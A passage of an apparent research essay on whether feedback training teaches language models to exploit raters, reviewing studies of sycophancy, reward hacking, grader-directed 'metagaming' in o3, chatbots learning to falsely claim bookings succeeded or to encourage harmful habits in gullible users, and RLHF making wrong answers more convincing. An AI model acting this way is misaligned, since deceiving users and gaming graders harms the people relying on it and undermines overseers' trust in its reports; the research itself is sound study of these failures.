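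How raters use their time probably matters more than how much they spend. In WebGPT's full procedure, for example, contractors spent part of their time checking references. The lawyers took more than twice as long to score documents with a rubric as to compare them, and they spent the extra time on the listed criteria, whether or not those criteria captured what made one document better.

### Pay and accountability

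Paying raters by the hour removes a reason to hurry but doesn't reward them for being right. Developers can pay for correct ratings only when they know the correct answer. When they don't, the obvious substitute is to reward raters for agreeing with one another, or to drop those who agree too rarely.

Agreement among raters is a risky substitute for accuracy because a rater can agree with others by predicting what they will choose. Suppose a chemist knows that a confident answer about lead is wrong but expects seven in ten other raters to prefer it. If the chemist gets a bonus for matching another rater, the chemist can expect to earn it 70% of the time by choosing the wrong answer and 30% of the time by choosing honestly. A chemist who wants the bonus will therefore score the wrong answer higher without being persuaded by it.

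The same incentive can spread a shortcut through a whole group. Imagine raters who check the facts and, like WebGPT's contractors, agree with one another on 73% of pairs. Now suppose some raters simply pick the longer answer, and that length has nothing to do with correctness. Two of these raters always agree, because anyone can see which answer is longer. A checker and a length-picker agree half the time. If f is the share of other raters who go by length, the chance of earning the bonus is:

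for a rater who checks facts: 0.73 × (1 − f) + 0.5 × f

for a rater who picks the longer answer: 0.5 × (1 − f) + 1 × f

When no other raters go by length, checking pays better because it produces agreement with another rater 73% of the time, against 50% for going by length. The two strategies pay the same when about 32% of the group goes by length. Above that share, the remaining raters can earn more by switching to length, and they also save the time it takes to check. Agreement then climbs toward 100% while accuracy falls to 50%.

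Real raters are more conscientious than this, and most would not know how their colleagues decide. But a confident tone, neat headings or any other feature that raters can see at a glance and expect others to like could take the place of length. Yang and colleagues warn that even high agreement between raters may reflect surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

Gold answers avoid the problem only if some of them contradict the shortcut. If the longer answer is right in nearly every test item, a rater who judges by length will pass. A developer could include pairs where the longer or more confident answer is wrong, much as essay trainers could show their raters long essays with low scores. The rewritten legal documents in *JudgmentBench* come close to this kind of test, and most of the lawyers' original preference disappeared.

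Accountability to a reviewer has a similar weakness, because a contractor who knows what the reviewer likes can satisfy the reviewer without checking anything. That is harder to do if the contractor has to name the page that supports a claim. Greater care can also increase susceptibility. It made the students in Chaiken's experiment less open to charm but more open to a long list of points, the kind of text language models produce most easily.

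### Fewer errors or different ones

The conditions that seem most likely to reduce errors all give the rater something besides the answer's wording to judge it by. Frame-of-reference training does this when the practice answers have reliable target scores, and a narrow criterion does it when it names the fact to look for. Expertise helps when the rater already knows the fact or has clear evidence available, as the researchers in the anchoring trial did.

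Warning raters about particular biases, giving them broad rubrics and paying them to agree are more likely to replace one kind of error with another. Training raters to avoid particular errors made their ratings look less biased but no more accurate. The legal rubrics removed the preference for length and most of the preference for quality. Paying raters to agree could make their errors more uniform without making them less common.

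A tactic that works on the public may fail with raters who have learned to distrust it, even if they have picked up new errors in place of the old ones. This supports the weak conclusion that a model's pretrained knowledge of persuasion helps it less with raters than with the public. But the new errors are also consistent from batch to batch, so feedback training can still teach a model to exploit them. For example, a rubric may always give points for a section on risks, or a team may have learned to prefer short answers.

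## Does a model need to know its raters before training begins?

Raters may have habits that no sales manual describes, such as always giving points for a section on risks or distrusting long answers. The fourth premise of the skeptical argument is that a model has no easy way to learn such habits. If so, the model has to rely on what it knows about the public, which may not apply to its raters.

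But feedback training can reinforce an answer that appeals to a rater's habit even if the model knows nothing about that habit. As with a confident tone, the model only has to include a section on risks in some of its answers about lead in tap water. If those answers score higher, training makes the section more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can consistently do what earns a high reward without having any internal representation of reward.

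A tactic can spread in this way if the model sometimes uses it and it raises the score even slightly. Something similar happens with best-of-N, where a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. If a tactic appears in 5% of answers, at least one of 16 candidates will contain it 56% of the time.

### How a small advantage grows

RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the ideal result of training would be a model that always gives the single highest-scoring answer. With it, the ideal result is:

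new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

In this formula, exp is the exponential function, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets the reward change the model more. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or a correctness check.

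Now suppose a tactic adds a fixed amount, δ, to the reward of any answer, and the model uses it equally often with good and bad content. Its effect follows in three steps:

1. Take two answers with the same content, one with the tactic and one without. If the plain answer earns reward r, the formula multiplies its probability by exp(r/β) and that of the other answer by exp((r + δ)/β).
2. The second factor is exp(δ/β) times the first. Z is the same for both answers, so it makes no difference to the comparison.
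3. This ratio is the same whatever the content, so it also applies to the total probability of all answers with the tactic, compared with all answers without it.

Therefore:

new odds of using the tactic = old odds × exp(δ/β)

The odds are the probability that the model uses the tactic divided by the probability that it does not. A starting frequency of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.

We can estimate δ with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If an answer with the tactic beats an otherwise equal answer 56% of the time, δ is ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(0.24/0.1), or about 11, from 1/19 to about 0.59. The frequency therefore rises from 5% to 37%.

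The table gives the result for several win rates, always starting from 5% with β = 0.1.

| How often the tactic wins | δ | Factor applied to the odds | Final frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.49 | 134 | 88% |
| 56% | 0.24 | 11 | 37% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.7% |

Suppose the tactic wins 62% of the time with the public and 56% with trained raters. A model trained on the public's votes would use it in 88% of answers, but one trained on the raters' judgments would use it in only 37%. The skeptic is therefore right that weaker carry-over matters a great deal, since a 6-point difference in win rate leads to a 51-point difference in use.

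However, 37% is still more than seven times the starting frequency. Even raters who favor the tactic only 51% of the time, a preference too small for a supervisor to notice, increase its frequency by almost half. The higher win rates in the table are realistic for some tactics, since padded peer reviews had a 61% to 65% chance of outscoring the originals among expert evaluators.

Training nearly eliminates a tactic that raters dislike, however well it works on the public. A model that had learned from pretraining to impress people with irrelevant citations would largely stop using them if its raters marked them down.

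These frequencies depend heavily on β, and 0.1 is only an illustration. At a win rate of 56%, the final frequency would be about 6% if β were 1 and 87% if β were 0.05.

### Where the calculation fails

A real tactic rarely adds the same amount of reward to every answer. For example, confident answers may also contain more errors, and raters may catch some of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a condition that still holds in such cases. Training makes a behavior more common when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among answers that show the behavior than among those that don't. It multiplies the odds of the behavior by the ratio of the two averages.

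This average depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose plain answers all earn a reward of 0, and 99 out of 100 flattering answers are clumsy and earn −0.1, so they win slightly less than half the time against plain ones. The other one is skillful and earns 1, so it wins 73% of the time. Flattering answers score worse on average, but with β = 0.1 the odds of flattery rise about 220-fold, which raises its frequency from 5% to 92%, and almost all of it is now skillful. Raters can therefore teach a model to use a tactic even if they score nearly every attempt at it below a plain answer.

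When the penalty for drifting is strong, the average reward matters more than the highest scores, which can support the skeptic's case. Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias by averaging the log-odds of winning over pairs of answers to the same prompt, instead of counting wins. A tactic might win 57% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, because raters notice a fabricated reference. It would win 51.8% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds would be slightly negative (−0.04), so weak training pressure would make it rarer. Experts may therefore discourage a tactic even if they recognize it only occasionally, provided they reject it firmly when they do.

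Shapira and colleagues also tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection with a model that had not been told to agree or disagree. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. So the reward gap, though measured on answers the researchers had asked for, predicted the direction of the change in answers the model gave without such instructions.

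The formula also describes an ideal result that real training only approaches. Korbak and colleagues note that a real language model may not be able to match the ideal probabilities. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance. If training stops early, the model may use a tactic much less often than the table shows.

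Another assumption is that raters' tastes stay the same. Developers often collect new ratings of the current model's answers, and a rater who has read the same confident opening two hundred times may begin to dislike it. Training on those ratings would then slow or reverse the spread of that opening.

### How cheap is it to learn from feedback?

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned δ correctly, which requires enough comparisons in which only one answer uses the tactic. Distinguishing a win rate of 56% from 50% with reasonable confidence (two standard errors) takes about 280 such comparisons. If 5% of answers use the tactic, only about one pair in ten qualifies, so the developer would need about 2,900 comparisons in total. For a win rate of 51%, the total would be about 105,000.

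A moderate preference therefore takes little data to learn. Noise in a small dataset may hide a very slight one. Noise can also make raters appear to prefer a feature they don't like, and training then makes that feature more common.

Knowing the raters in advance would still help with unusual tactics, because it would raise the old probability in the formula. Suppose a section on risks wins 56% of comparisons because the rubric gives points for it. A model that includes one in 5% of its answers before training will include one in 37% afterward. A model that starts at 1 in every 2,000 answers will reach only about 0.6%, and one that starts at zero will stay there however large the reward.

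Rarity is a bigger obstacle than the formula implies, because the model learns only from answers it produces during training. The second model would include a section on risks in about five of every 10,000 answers. But a rare tactic can still become common if the developer repeats the process, starting each round with the newly trained model. A second round at the same win rate would raise the frequency from 0.6% to about 6%.

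A confident tone, a long list of points and agreement with the user are common in pretraining text, so a model will produce them even without information about its raters. The fourth premise is more plausible for tactics that suit one rubric or one team of raters and rarely appear elsewhere.

The prompt can also reveal the rater's opinions when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having different people write and rate, because raters tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, a model trained this way could learn to agree with whatever the prompt suggests, without any knowledge of who wrote it.

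### What public text reveals about raters

A model may also have read about raters before training begins. Lambert's labeling instructions, WebGPT's account of its procedure and Flannery's complaints about freelance rating work are all public. Korbak and colleagues include a paragraph that would help a model guess who its raters were in 2022. Most RLHF studies they looked at recruited crowdworkers only in the United States or in the United States and Southeast Asia. In two projects, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. They also warn that crowdworkers may be biased toward particular varieties of language.

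Research on annotator bias is even more useful. Papers about raters' bias toward assertive or agreeable answers describe the tactics and often measure their effects. A model could learn more about winning raters' approval from these papers than it could infer from sermons and advertisements, which is another reason to doubt the first premise.

Public information has gaps, though, because much of it describes projects from several years ago and a data company has little reason to publish its current manual. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company's web crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in, which would exclude instructions on a contractor's private portal. A manual leaked to an open website or posts on a public forum for raters could still enter the training data. Anthropic also trains on private datasets, whose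 contents it does not list.

The card contains little information about the raters. According to its short section on crowd workers, Anthropic finds them through data work platforms, and their tasks include choosing between answers. A model trained on public text might therefore learn a lot about how companies hired raters in 2022 but little about who is rating its own answers.

A model that has this information won't necessarily use it. It might correctly answer a question about annotators' preference for confident answers, yet write no more confidently when a rater will score the result.

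### Do models act on documents about rewards?

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether reading about a behavior makes a model more likely to adopt it. The behavior was reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers generated two large sets of documents that resembled ordinary pretraining text. One set described a fictional world in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often hacks its rewards, and the other described a world in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of the behavior.

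Further training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking in the largest model from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second set lowered it to 3.5%. The tasks included writing a product review that a model could exaggerate and describing a painting in impressive but empty language. A smaller model trained on the first set also agreed more with users' political views after a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting.

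More realistic training removed most of these effects. Hu and colleagues found no significant effect on political agreement after models had supervised training on Anthropic's production data, though smaller effects remained after some kinds of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, models seldom reasoned about reward after ordinary supervised training. The researchers then trained them on a task that encouraged reward hacking, and the models previously trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. Text from an earlier stage may therefore still affect what a model learns later.

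Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge using an unusually large volume of text, with about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the pro-hacking set. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* nevertheless concludes from this work that publishing descriptions of dangerous AI behavior could make models more likely to engage in it. The same concern could apply to papers that list raters' weaknesses, although those papers also help developers correct those weaknesses.

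These documents described how Claude behaves, so the model may simply have acted like the Claude it had read about. The fourth premise depends more on whether a model uses information about what its graders like. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 project by Marks and colleagues, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which trained models on documents about what reward models prefer. The models then behaved accordingly. This shows that a model can use such information, but the researchers planted these beliefs deliberately, and ordinary pretraining text may not have the same effect.

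Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a more controlled test on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so that the copies had no behavior to imitate.

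Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents' claims about the grader influenced the late version far more than the early one. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a model respond more strongly to what it has read about its graders. The researchers had invented the preferences in the documents, so false claims about the graders can also influence the late version.

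The experiment differs considerably from the case of a rater reading an answer about lead. The grader in the documents was an automated program, and the tasks all involved coding, where models receive especially heavy training against automatic tests. Each copy also trained on about 20 million tokens of text repeating the same few claims, whereas mentions of raters in ordinary pretraining data are much more scattered.

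Even then, models in early experiments could reliably state the new belief when asked but often failed to apply it to a task, so the researchers changed their method to make the belief more prominent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It describes about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their training tasks. The researchers hoped the documents might prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misbehavior, but the documents did not do so.

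### Reasoning about graders during training

Models sometimes reason about their graders without any such documents. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined o3's written reasoning at different stages of training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about scoring or supervision that lies outside the scenario the model has been given, such as a hidden test or a possible monitor. Metagaming became more common during reinforcement learning, in tests of both ability and behavior. Longer reasoning could explain the increase only partly, because metagaming also increased in tasks where reasoning length stayed about the same.

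Metagaming can lead a model to misjudge what its graders want. For example, a model might recognize that it is being tested on whether it would refuse a dangerous instruction, and still conclude that obeying would earn the reward. In samples of real use, the researchers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

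Other companies' models show similar signs. In Anthropic's September 2026 card, models mentioned grading more often in coding tasks than in tasks designed to teach good behavior. Some of this reasoning may not appear in the written text. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a coding task in which the model copied from a reference solution and presented its choice as normal engineering. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words produced a phrase about making the work look like good practice rather than just an attempt to match the grader. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false details and does not treat its output as a reliable account of the model's thinking.

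This evidence mostly concerns automated grading of code and agent tasks, and it doesn't show that a model can identify a human rater's preferences. But reasoning about graders could help a model overcome the main limit on learning from feedback, which is that training can't reward a tactic the model never tries. A model that guesses that its rubric has an item on risks will include a section on risks far more often than one in 2,000 answers. The scores then reinforce the guess if it is right and discourage it if it is wrong, so the model can start with a poor idea of its raters and still improve.

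## What happened when models were trained on public or on skilled feedback?

Experiments with feedback from chatbot users show what a model learns when nobody has screened or instructed the people it has to please.

### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. Training ran in rounds, each using new conversations with the updated chatbot.

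In one scenario, users asked for a ticket and the booking tool failed. They could not see the error and tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Despite earlier safety training, the chatbot went from giving sensible advice to encouraging the habit within a few rounds.

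Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers ran a version in which 98% of the simulated users rewarded good advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It still identified these users from other cues when the descriptions left out their gullibility.

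A chatbot can do this only if it can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, encouraging a drug habit will earn a thumbs-up from 2 users in 100 and a thumbs-down from most of the rest, so training will soon remove the behavior. A chatbot that recognizes those two users can encourage only them, without losing approval from the others.

Williams and colleagues use this difference to explain why annotators are harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators on average. The main exception is a project where annotators hold the conversations they rate, as Anthropic's early crowdworkers did. The explanation is one of the better arguments for the skeptic because it depends on the rater's anonymity and would hold even if raters were no more careful than the public. But it doesn't rule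 out tactics that need no information about the reader, such as padding and a confident tone.

The researchers also tried using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. With this filter, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all, which was harder to detect. Stricter judging may lead a model to replace a crude tactic with a subtler one, and this could happen with expert raters too.

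Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable and did not test real users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found similar results in advertising and politics when they optimized models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were explicitly told to be truthful.

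### Real users at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, combined feedback from the public and from expert annotators in the same training runs. They built one reward model from the annotators' judgments of which answers were more helpful, and another from the reactions of people using Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, who could mark a reply with a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. A third reward model scored safety.

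The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight given to the hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye before the conversation was over, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. The model is unlikely to have learned this from reading about persuasion. It learned a peculiarity of its raters from their feedback, though the fourth premise is that it has no easy way to do so.

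The drop in helpfulness offers some support for the second premise, because it suggests that annotators may not prefer the replies users love. However, Han and colleagues found that the two rewards generally rose and fell together. They attribute the drop to limited training, since training that goes toward hearts leaves less for improving helpfulness. The helpfulness scores also came from a reward model, and no annotators judged the finished versions.

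The reward model trained on hearts was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It would probably add little to the score of the correct answer about lead in tap water, and might score whichever answer was more cheerful higher.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

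The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift larger. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

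Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard tests of the model's behavior also looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had expert testers talk at length with each new model. They were experienced model designers who knew the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and some felt that this one was slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

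Journalists' accounts suggest a clearer warning than OpenAI's does. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected to the version known internally as HH. A team member said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also reports that the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. But OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

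This episode supports the skeptic in one respect. Ordinary users rewarded flattery, while people with training and a written standard disliked it or at least noticed something wrong. This seems to match the pattern with irrelevant citations, which worked on the public but put off experts.

But OpenAI's testers had long conversations with a model and formed an impression of its character, whereas a contracted rater usually judges one reply or a pair. A single warm reply to someone worried about their water may look kind, and a reader might recognize the flattery only after the tenth, so a rater who scored these replies one at a time could have approved each of them.

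It is also unclear how much credit skilled raters deserve, because OpenAI did not explain what its primary reward signal consisted of or how much of it came from people. The company published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' clicks.

Some of the trouble began earlier. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the report, describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored after the withdrawal also had problems with sycophancy. Annotators may have contributed to these earlier problems, but users may have too, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it normally uses thumbs-up signals to teach its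 models.

Research on many models has not settled whether feedback training generally increases sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning made sycophancy worse, but argues that findings conflict partly because of how researchers measure it. A common measure is how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, which also depends on how sure the model was at first. If one model is 90% sure that boiling leaves lead in the water, another is 60% sure, and a user's objection lowers both figures by 15 points, only the second model changes its answer. The paper finds that training after pretraining affects how firmly a model holds its answers much more than it affects how far a user's claim moves the model. So if a model changes its answers more often after feedback training, that does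 not prove that raters taught it to give in.

### Wrong answers and screened evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested screened people directly to see whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers. They used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the reading task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, from the APPS benchmark, it wrote a Python program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

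Both models were small even for the time: Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. The researchers first trained them to imitate existing answers and programs, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three reward signals:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model that learned from public votes on Arena.
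- **Programming:** an automatic reward for passing the two easiest of the benchmark's tests for the problem.

The automatic reward for programming also imitated human evaluators. In a pilot study, the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program and relied on them heavily. The reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as closely as two evaluators agreed with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with their judgments at only 0.49.

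For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 people through Upwork and kept 35 after ten practice items. They removed those with very low accuracy, especially anyone who simply agreed with the model. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For programming, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They kept 10 after removing those who were careless or appeared to be submitting ChatGPT's work.

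Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage. An average passage has roughly 3,700 words and would take about 15 minutes to read, so they could only search it for the relevant part. Evaluators who judged programs had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

Unlike most raters, these evaluators earned more for being right. On the reading task, a correct judgment paid $3 and an incorrect one $1.50. On the programming task, evaluators who claimed to be certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who answered "unsure" earned $2. An evaluator who guessed at random and claimed to be certain would therefore earn $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a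 true probability.

The most important measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The table also gives the overall error rate, which includes correct answers that evaluators rejected.

| Task and reward | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
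|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general (Arena votes) | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models' answers were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

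Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the condition, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people did not cause these results. Evaluators also tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

In the reading task, the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. One argument about open-access journals included made-up statistics, and the evaluator who accepted it cited them as a reason. Before RLHF, the arguments were sometimes irrelevant or contradictory. In one case the model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot.

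Some of the programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it failed the evaluator's first test. The later model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately), so evaluators often stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their tests.

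Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers and programs. The false positive rate rose much less than with the ordinary rewards. The reading model became more accurate, but its explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. This suggests that flaws in the ordinary rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

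### Did the public's preferences carry over?

The Arena condition is a rough test of the third premise because its reward came from public votes, while the evaluators who judged the finished model had passed a trial and earned more for accuracy. If tactics that win public votes mostly failed on screened people, training on this reward should not have made the evaluators much more likely to accept wrong answers. But their false positive rate rose by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 24.1-point rise under the reward built from judgments of similar arguments.

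These results don't show exactly how much of the effect carries over to the public, because no members of the public judged the same wrong answers. The public's false positive rate might have risen by 25 points or by 50. The evaluators were good readers, but they weren't experts on the passages and didn't have enough time to become experts. The reading model also went from making incoherent arguments to making coherent ones, which would probably impress almost anyone, whereas a modern model's arguments are coherent before this training starts.

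### Problems in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this study and reran part of it. Carroll also worked on the experiments with simulated users. Their trained models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B. They looked for the reason in the original code and found two serious problems.

Neither reward model for the reading task had access to the story during reinforcement learning. They received only the question, the two options and the language model's argument, so they could not check the argument against the text and could only reward it for looking right.

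The model in training had a similar problem, because the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked enough information to answer the questions. Without that information, a model can do little better than guess, but it can still learn to make its guesses sound convincing.

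The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it chose an answer, and their instructions described a checker that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to about 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

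The critics also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened stories. Accuracy hardly improved, but unlike in the original study, it did not fall while the reward rose. The full stories therefore seem to explain most of the gain in accuracy. The newer model or the new instructions must explain why accuracy did not fall even with the shortened stories, but the critics did not test these two changes separately.

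The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the corrected model's remaining errors are. At 72% accuracy, 28% of its answers are wrong. If evaluators still accepted 70.2% of those wrong answers, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 35% in the original experiment. That would be a large improvement for users, even though the evaluators would be no harder to fool.

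### The authors' reply

The original authors replied that they had used flawed supervision deliberately, to study what a model learns from an imperfect grader. They did not prompt the model to deceive people or explicitly reward it for doing so. They left the story out to imitate a person with too little time to check a long article, and earlier studies of human judges had also restricted what they could read. They noted that the stories were shortened because popular training software commonly cuts text, and many companies cannot afford to train on long documents as the largest laboratories can.

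The critics had already answered part of this. The judges in one of those earlier studies could not read the whole story but had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The critics also complained that the paper does not mention the restrictions. This is not entirely fair, because an appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them. But the main description of the reward signals omits this, and a reader could easily assume that the reward models had the story.

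Real raters often cannot check everything, as the paper claims. A contractor with four minutes and no internet access is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't shown the story. But a rater with no access to the text under discussion would be unusual, and WebGPT's contractors had the sources in front of them. Training a model mainly on questions it cannot answer is harder to defend as realistic, since a developer who wanted correct answers would try to avoid it.

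### What survives for each task

For the reading task, the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading has lost most of its support. The model became more accurate in the corrected run, which used the same kind of general reward based on people's preferences. When a reward model can compare an argument with the text, being right seems to be an easier way to score well than inventing evidence.

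The evidence on carry-over from the same task is stronger. The reward model did not have the story, so it could score an argument only on how it looked, and it had learned what looks good from public votes. Screened evaluators who had the story then accepted many more of the resulting wrong answers. The flaw in the training explains why the model learned persuasion instead of accuracy, but not why persuasion that appealed to the public also worked on these evaluators. The result therefore still counts against the third premise, at least for people who have only three minutes.

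The criticism weakens the programming result less. The critics found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they did not retrain the programming model. Its reward was flawed in a more ordinary way, since passing a few easy tests is a common substitute for correctness.

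The programming result is little evidence of what models know from pretraining about persuading the public, because few advertisements or speeches explain how to write a program that passes a student's first four tests. The model learned to do this from a reward that imitated the evaluators, and the method worked on tests the model had never seen, written by people who could run the code. This is a problem for the fourth premise, although the researchers made the task easier by basing the reward on a study of these evaluators' habits. A reward model trained on raters' judgments would have to learn such habits from the data.

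### Feedback from better-informed evaluators

Much of this evidence suggests that what evaluators can check matters at least as much as who they are. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by changing only what the evaluator knew. A chatbot advised simulated customers choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the training feedback.

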